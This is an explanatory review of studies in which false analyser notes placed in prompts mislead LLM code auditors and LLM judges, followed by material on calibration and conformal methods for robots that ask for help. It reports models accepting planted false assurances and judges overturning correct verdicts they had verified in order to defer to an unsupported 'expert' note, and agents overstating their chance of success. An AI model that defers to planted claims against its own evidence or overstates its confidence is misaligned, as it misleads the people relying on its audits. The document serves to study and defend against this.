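Liu and Gao used pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset of security fixes in C and C++. Each pair contains a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after the fix. An auditor should call the first version vulnerable and the second safe. The study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors, and 16,572 audits.

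The researchers wrote their own analyser, which lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, it records the conditions that always hold when the program reaches it, and any *concern*, meaning something the function does not guarantee.

One pair comes from GPAC, an open-source multimedia program. The function uses a number, `pps_id`, to access memory, and this number should be between 0 and 255. The vulnerable version does not reject negative numbers, so a negative `pps_id` could make the program access memory it should not. The patch changed the test on line 11 to `(pps_id<0) || (pps_id > 255)`, which also rejects negative values.

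The true notes on the vulnerable version include the concern about negative values. To create a false assurance, Liu and Gao replaced this concern with a claim that line 12 checks that pps_id is at least 0. Line 12 is only `return -1;`, which exits the function, so anyone who reads it can see the claim is wrong. The corresponding false alarm is a note on the patched version claiming that nothing rules out a negative value, although line 11 now does.

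The models audited functions under six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations near the fix, only true notes about other operations, false assurances, and false alarms. The most useful comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations, because the code and the subject of the notes stay the same.

### Missed vulnerabilities and correctly cleared patches

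Here are the results for the first four configurations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, with true notes → with false assurances | Patched functions cleared, with true notes → with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

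When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had detected with true notes, and detected one that it had missed with true notes. When given false alarms, it correctly cleared eight more patched functions than with true notes, and still cleared all those it had cleared before. The figures for deepseek-v4-pro are rough because they come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind.

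Accepting a false claim may explain only part of deepseek-chat's 11-point drop in detection. The true notes on a vulnerable function include a correct warning about the flaw, which the false-assurance notes leave out. True notes near the fix raised detection by about six points compared with no notes, though this gain was not statistically significant. Losing the warning could therefore account for about half of the drop.

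The prompt also gave the models a reason to trust the notes by describing the analysis as "exact for this function's code". This helps explain why a model would defer to a false note, but not why the models treated the two kinds of false note differently, since the description applied to both.

True notes helped little overall. Giving deepseek-chat all the analyser's findings raised its accuracy by two percentage points, with a confidence interval of −3 to +7 points. A company that adds an analyser's notes to a model's prompt may therefore lose more from false notes than it gains from true ones.

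### Why an alarm starts a search and an assurance ends one

When deepseek-chat received a false alarm, it usually looked at the flagged operation, found the supposedly missing check, and dismissed the alarm. When it received a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Similarly, someone reading a mammogram may stop searching too early because a mark is missing.

An automatic search for phrases of disagreement found that deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, but this method misses some disagreements. Based on a sample of answers annotated by two language models, the DeepSeek models rejected an estimated 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances. Among the first four configurations, only qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms (45% versus 36%).

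False assurances might simply be harder to disprove. To reject a false alarm, a model needs to find one check, but to reject a false assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate task that asked only whether the code supported them:

| Claims | Share that the model called false |
|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% |
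| False alarms | 79% |
| True assurances | 2% |
| True concerns | 45% |

When the model had to check the notes, it could disprove nearly as many false assurances as false alarms, so it accepted false assurances during the audits mainly because it did not check them. False assurances were also somewhat harder to disprove, which contributed to the problem. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model disproved every false claim in 48 of the patched functions but in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

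The good results on false alarms may also depend on the model being able to see the supposedly missing check. Liu and Gao gave the models one function at a time, and in their false alarms that function always contained the check. In a real program, the check may be in another file. In Xiong and Zhang's test on C and C++ alarms, an agent that could explore the code recognised 95.5% of false alarms, while a model given a single prompt recognised 36.4%. Most of this gain came from moving between files and working over several turns.

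### Measuring which way the verdicts move

A model can seem unaffected by false notes when it is judged only by accuracy. With true notes, qwen-plus labeled 77% of functions vulnerable, so it detected most real vulnerabilities even when the notes were false. A model that labels so many functions vulnerable also has little room to label more of them vulnerable when it receives false alarms. But on a later sample, false assurances cut qwen-plus's detection rate from 89% to 78%.

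Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes move verdicts towards the false claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for patched functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The shift is positive when the model followed the false notes and negative when it moved away from them. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift is about +0.08, because two of the ten lost functions received no verdict rather than "safe". The alarm shift is about −0.12, so the asymmetry is about 0.20. The asymmetry would be zero if the model had followed both kinds of false note equally.

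Apart from missing verdicts, each shift is the change in accuracy with its sign reversed. The measure is useful for comparing the two directions, but it does not fully correct for a model's tendency to favor one verdict. A model that calls most functions vulnerable has more verdicts that a false assurance could change than a false alarm could, and this alone could make the asymmetry positive. But it cannot explain why the alarm shift was negative on average.

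The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results for the first four configurations, so they tested it again on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

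Liu and Gao wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running the new models, and recorded digital fingerprints of both files. They published the files only after collecting the data, and no outside party confirmed the earlier date, so readers have to trust that the files were written first. The replication is still better evidence than the original four results.

A bare verdict may affect a model differently from a claim about a specific line of code, because the verdict gives the model nothing specific to check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models only that an earlier analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. The models' average susceptibility to this cue was 23.5%. The cue changed how willing they were to call code vulnerable, but did not help them tell vulnerable code from safe code.

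### Changes to the prompt, and a result that did not replicate

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions with false assurances:

| Change | Pairs used | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | +11 points |
| Delete all assurances, true and false | First set | No effect |
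| Print the cited line of code beside each note | First set | No effect |
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | First set | +18 points |
| Audit without notes, then reconsider with them | Development set | +5 points |
| Check claims separately and hide the refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check claims separately and show the refuted ones | Development set | +13 points |
| Audit first, then reconsider with separately checked notes | Development set | +6 points |

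When the researchers presented assurances as claims to verify, detection rose from 64% to 82% in the first test, and the increase remained highly significant after a correction for testing several methods. When they repeated the test on 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, a change that could easily have been chance. In the first test, they had chosen the best of four methods and measured its benefit on the same functions, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Developers can make the same mistake when they try several prompts on one small test set and keep the best.

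Printing the cited code had no effect, even though it made the contradiction visible. In the GPAC example, `return -1;` would appear beside the claim that line 12 checks pps_id.

Deleting the false assurances also left detection unchanged. This supports the view that the missing warning caused some of the drop in detection, since deleting the false claim did not restore the warning. An operation listed without any concern may also have looked safe. When the notes were true, deleting the assurances reduced detection by ten points, so deleting them was harmful overall.

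### Checking each claim in a separate call

The most successful method on the development set, which Liu and Gao call *verify-show*, works in three steps:

1. A program gives the model the function and a numbered list of the analyser's claims. The model does not have to decide whether the function is vulnerable. It labels each claim confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that settles it.
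2. The program keeps the confirmed claims and marks the unclear ones. It moves the refuted ones to a separate list, under a heading that the code contradicts them.
3. In a new call, the model audits the function with these sorted notes and gives its verdict.

In the first call, the model would look at line 12 of the GPAC function, find only `return -1;`, and label the claim refuted. In the audit, it would then read that the code contradicts the claim that pps_id is checked.

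After the failed replication, the researchers settled on the method and their hypotheses before running the final test on 300 new pairs. With verify-show, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, a gain of 12 percentage points (confidence interval 5 to 19). Its accuracy with true notes stayed the same, so verify-show did not simply make the model call more code vulnerable.

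For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, while its detection with true notes fell by five points. Neither change was statistically significant. The checking step may have caused the drop, since deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of true concerns in the earlier test. A company would have to test verify-show on its own model before relying on it.

Verify-show more than cancelled the harm from false assurances for deepseek-chat. Given the same vulnerable functions, the model detected about 60% of them with ordinary true notes and 66% with refuted false ones. A statement that the code contains no such check is in effect a correct alarm, and these models respond to alarms. This would explain both the higher detection rate and why hiding the refuted claims helped less than showing them.

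The method doubles the number of calls to the model, although the first call is short. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an analyser gives false assurances, which the study did not measure. If an analyser gave false assurances for 5% of vulnerable functions, verify-show would find about six more vulnerabilities per 1,000 vulnerable functions, assuming the gain for deepseek-chat held.

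Liu and Gao also designed their false assurances so that a reader could disprove them from the function alone. A real analyser's mistakes may be subtler, and a separate check might miss more of them. The functions in the main tests had at most 150 lines, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The results may not hold for an agent that can search a whole program and run its tests.

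### Judges that find the right answer and then defer

Tools and time to investigate do not always protect a model from a false claim. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied agents that judge whether another agent has completed its task. These judges could run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task. Each judged about 980 finished tasks three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They then repeated the test with an added note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no evidence. The totals below follow from their published counts:

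| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the notes, but also the most likely to change its verdict. Sonnet 4.6's low rate may partly reflect a preference for its own work, because it had done the tasks in two of the five datasets. But it also gave up fewer correct verdicts than Opus 4.7 in the other three.

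In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the agent, writing that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as this kind of over-trust, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. A separate checking step could help the code auditors, who did not check, but these judges had already checked.

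The effect was also the reverse of the one in code auditing. On four of the five datasets, a false note that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. On the database tasks, for example, the rates were 61% and 34%. This is probably because the expert's note did not specify which requirement the agent had failed to meet. A model can disprove an alarm about one missing check by finding the check, but if told only that a long task failed, it can nearly always find something debatable.

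The source and wording of a note also mattered. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that a failed attempt contained certain kinds of error. Sonnet then added 80% of the kinds it had not already reported when the claim came from a domain expert, 54% when it came from an automated checker, and 38% when it came from another language model. With the automated checker, the figure fell from 62% when the errors were described as "definitely" present to 22% when they were described as "possibly" present. An incorrect classifier output may therefore do less harm if the program that passes it on labels it as uncertain, though a correct warning would probably have less effect too.

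Brown and colleagues also tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. It cut the share of correct verdicts that false notes overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that true notes corrected from 30% to 12%. (The 18% is higher than Sonnet 4.6's overall rate in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

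Whether the instruction improves the results depends on how often the earlier reviewer is right when the two disagree. Let *r* be that proportion, and suppose that both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad. Per 100 disagreements, the instruction prevents 13 × (1 − *r*) harmful changes and 18 × *r* helpful ones. It therefore improves the results only if *r* is below about 42%, and makes them worse if *r* is higher.

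Not all the lost corrections reflect better judgement. Brown and colleagues found that only about a third of the helpful changes came from a new and decisive check. In one such case, a website blocked the judge from opening a list of films that an agent had cited. The judge assumed the agent was right when it had no note, but when given a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the list and saw the film was not on it. In another 29% of helpful changes, the judge simply adopted the expert's verdict, which happened to be correct.

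## Robots that ask for help when a calibrated score is not decisive

An unsure agent can ask a person instead of guessing, but it needs a rule for when to ask. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, derives this rule from the scores of the language model that plans the robot's actions, though such scores are often poor estimates of probability. Under certain assumptions, the rule guarantees a minimum rate of correct plans.

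### Overconfident scores and temperature scaling

A neural network that classifies images computes a number called a *logit* for each label, and the softmax formula converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that these scores were usually too high to be treated as probabilities. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an average confidence far above its accuracy. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, made more mistakes on the same photographs, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

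Networks are probably overconfident because of how they are trained. Training rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. Even after the network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. It is then just as confident about new images, where it makes more mistakes.

Engineers check for this with a *reliability diagram*. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

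ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%.

*Temperature scaling* is a simple correction that divides every logit z by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose the logits for three labels are 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the scores are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With T = 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The labels stay in the same order, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. But an agent that acts only when the top score is above 80% would act on the first set of scores and not on the second. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

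### How well current models are calibrated

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident on images like those in their training data. One such network, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. However, the correction could worsen calibration on badly corrupted images. At the most severe level of corruption, it raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 3.4 percentage points. This is plausible because the correction raises an underconfident network's confidence, while the corrupted images lowered its accuracy.

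Developers often have no access to a language model's internal scores and have to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105), but five models did worse than guessing. The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. The guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores worse than Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on all four types of question.

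Models seem to be much worse at predicting whether they will complete a long task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and succeeded 22% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each. These are the results for the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open:

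| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE across these five bins is 51%. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's estimates implied it would solve about 54. The model chose the problems using its own estimates, which favours those it had overrated, so its error might be smaller on a list chosen by someone else.

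The estimates still contained information. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, although nine successes are too few for a precise figure. An agent could use such estimates in KnowNo's procedure, which works with any score and requires fewer questions when the score ranks the options well. The cost rule for acting needs a true probability, so the agent could not use the estimates there directly.

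### The conformal procedure

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person telling a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot picks the metal one, it could start a fire.

KnowNo first prompts the language model with the person's instruction and a list of the objects in view. The model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds "an option not listed here" as E. The program then prompts the model to choose the correct letter and records the probability of each letter. It compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

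To decide which options are still plausible, KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a method that turns scores into a set of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

1. The engineers collect n situations like those the robot will face and mark the correct option in each. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each case a score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option.
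3. They choose an acceptable error rate e, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − e)⌉-th smallest. This score is q. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the correct option or stops the robot if that option is missing.

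Suppose n = 99 and e = 0.1. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.28. Given four options with probabilities of 0.55, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.04, it keeps the first two and asks the person which one they want. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, it would act on the first option without asking.

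The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new situation has its own, unknown score, which brings the total to 100 when added to the 99 calibration scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the correct option stays in the set.

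This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being right. If the model often gives the correct option a low probability, q will be high, so the robot will keep more options and ask for help more often. A bad model therefore takes more of the person's time but doesn't lower the guaranteed success rate. The number of calibration cases does limit the guarantee. With 99 cases and e = 0.005, the formula sets q to the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option every time.

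### Success and help rates on real robots

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several simpler rules. Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total passes the target success rate, which would work if the probabilities were calibrated. In other rules, the model lists the plausible options itself or states whether it is certain. In simulated tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Running the model 20 times with varied prompts and counting its answers also did well at some settings, but took 20 times the computation. In some situations the model never chose the right option in 20 tries, so this method could not include it.

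The researchers then tested real robots on two tasks. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences, with a target of 75%, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
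| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers adjusted Simple Set's target until it matched KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods' help rates can be compared fairly. Somebody using Simple Set in practice would not know which adjustment to make. When the researchers gave both methods a 75% target in food sorting, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of steps and KnowNo at 58%.

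In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail while carrying out a correct one, for example by dropping a bowl.

The robot reached 87% planning success in the kitchen tasks by asking for help in 67% of them. Its plans were right in 62% of tasks without help, so it would have needed help in only 25% if it could tell exactly when its first choice was wrong. Some of the extra questions were still useful, because many instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the robot should ask about those even when its guess would have been right. When the language model was replaced with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the question, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%.

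### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of a robot's tasks are simple and it succeeds at 95% of them, it can fail at 30% of the difficult ones and still average 90%. The difficult tasks may also be the dangerous ones.

The guarantee also allows the robot to be right less than 90% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks and acts alone in 40. If all ten permitted failures fall among those 40, only 75% of its unassisted actions are correct. A supervisor who assumed that each unassisted action was 90% certain to be correct would be relying on the robot too much.

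The success rate also depends on which calibration cases happen to be chosen. With 99 cases and e = 0.1, about 6% of possible calibration sets would produce a threshold with a long-run success rate below 85%. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a smaller e, to be 99% sure that their calibration set yields at least the target success rate. For a target of 85%, they have to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling the 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

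KnowNo assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person chose wrongly in three of the 60 tasks where the robot asked, the success rate would fall from 90% to as low as 87%. The finding that radiologists followed wrong AI ratings suggests that this could easily happen, especially if the robot lists its options in order of probability. KnowNo does this when several options are acceptable, and asks the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one.

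It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. In practice an object detector may supply this text, and if it labels the metal bowl as plastic, the model may not flag either bowl as dangerous. KnowNo therefore protects against the planner's uncertainty but can still treat a classifier's label as fact. Ren and colleagues hoped to include the detector's uncertainty in later versions.

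### Plans with several steps

If a robot had a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of five steps, and its errors were independent, it would complete only 77% of tasks without an error. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. For each calibration task, the program finds the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step. The task's score is one minus that probability, so a task whose correct options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.6. The program calculates q from these scores as before and applies the same threshold at every step. If the correct option with the lowest probability passes the threshold, the correct options at all the other steps do too, so the guarantee holds for the complete plan.

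A robot's actions also change what it sees next, so a mistake could put it in a situation unlike any in the calibration set. The guarantee still holds, because a task with a mistake already counts as a failure. However, longer tasks tend to have a lower score at their weakest step, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more questions.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the robot's requests for help by training the language model for this use. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct action. Their method adds a penalty when both the correct action and its strongest rival are above the threshold, because the robot would then have to ask. It recalculates the threshold regularly during training because the model's probabilities keep changing. They report fewer requests for help and smaller sets of actions above the threshold than with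 other training methods. Engineers still have to calibrate the finished model in the usual way.

### When conditions change

Suppose engineers calibrate a robot in one kitchen so that the correct option falls below the threshold in 10% of cases, then move it to another building where this happens in 25% of cases. Its success rate drops to 75%, and the procedure does not detect the change. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when robots should call for help, tests conformal methods separately on familiar scenes and on scenes with new objects and positions, because the guarantee formally holds only for familiar scenes.

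One response is to set a more cautious threshold from the start. Robust conformal prediction chooses a threshold that still works if the new conditions differ from the old ones by up to a chosen amount. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with generative models to plan safely in changed environments. However, someone has to decide in advance how large a change to allow for. The guarantee no longer holds if the actual change is larger, but allowing for a large change makes the robot ask about almost everything.

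Another response is to keep adjusting the threshold q, as online conformal prediction does. It raises q whenever the correct option was missing from the set and lowers q whenever it was included. For a target error rate of 10%, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the two balance when the correct option is missing in one case out of ten. This controls the error rate over a long period, but the robot may make many mistakes just after a sudden change.

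The adjustment also requires someone to tell the robot what the right option was. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to robots that get this feedback only some of the time. A robot that got feedback only when it asked for help would never learn about its confident mistakes. To catch these, it could occasionally ask a person to check an action it was ready to take alone, much as a company can re-examine a random sample of the alerts an agent has closed.

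Some newer robots don't choose from a list of options. They use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these models are also miscalibrated. They propose averaging the model's confidence over several versions of the instruction, and correcting different parts of an action separately with a variant of temperature scaling.

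### The cost of a question

KnowNo applies the same threshold to every decision, even though some mistakes are far worse than others. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that the method guarantees coverage but does not find the policy with the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a question, which takes a person's time, 3 for putting a snack in the wrong drawer, and 1,000 for putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The robot should ask when the loss from a question is smaller than the expected loss from a mistake, so it should ask about the drawer if it is less than 67% sure and about the bowl if it is less than 99.9% sure. This policy needs calibrated probabilities, which conformal prediction was designed not to require.

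A robot can also learn from experience which questions are useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on records of how much human interventions had helped. Their robots explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. Novice operators got better support, and experts did no worse. Unlike KnowNo, this approach allows for help being late or useless, but it doesn't guarantee a success rate.

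### Language-model agents that ask or abstain

Most recent work on agents that use software tools relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates at each step how much the user's request leaves open, from 0 (complete) to 1 (critical details missing), and must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal.

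Both methods deal with unclear requests. They would not necessarily help an agent that understood its task but received a false result from a classifier, because the request would already be clear. That agent would need an estimate of whether its work is correct.

Such estimates are hard to get from the agent itself. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' predictions before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though the predictions were based on less information. The differences were not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which fits the results for code auditors, which checked claims of danger more carefully than claims of safety. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead train a small separate model to estimate the chance of success from the full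 record of the agent's actions. They report better calibration than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more likely to abstain when it can't answer. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found better Brier scores at standard and high reasoning effort than at low. But they also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

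Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for abstaining. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used recordings in which a person had flagged unsafe behaviour to build a warning system with a guaranteed miss rate. They used it to predict when a drone would fail to fly through a gate. A company could do the same with an agent's past failures, choosing a confidence threshold that would have flagged 90% of them.

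Even with a low miss rate, the unflagged work can be unreliable. In Khaitan and colleagues' data, flagging every problem with a stated chance of success below 80% would have caught 72 of the 78 failures, or 92%, but also six of the nine successes. The model solved only three of the nine problems left unflagged, because failures were far more common than successes overall.
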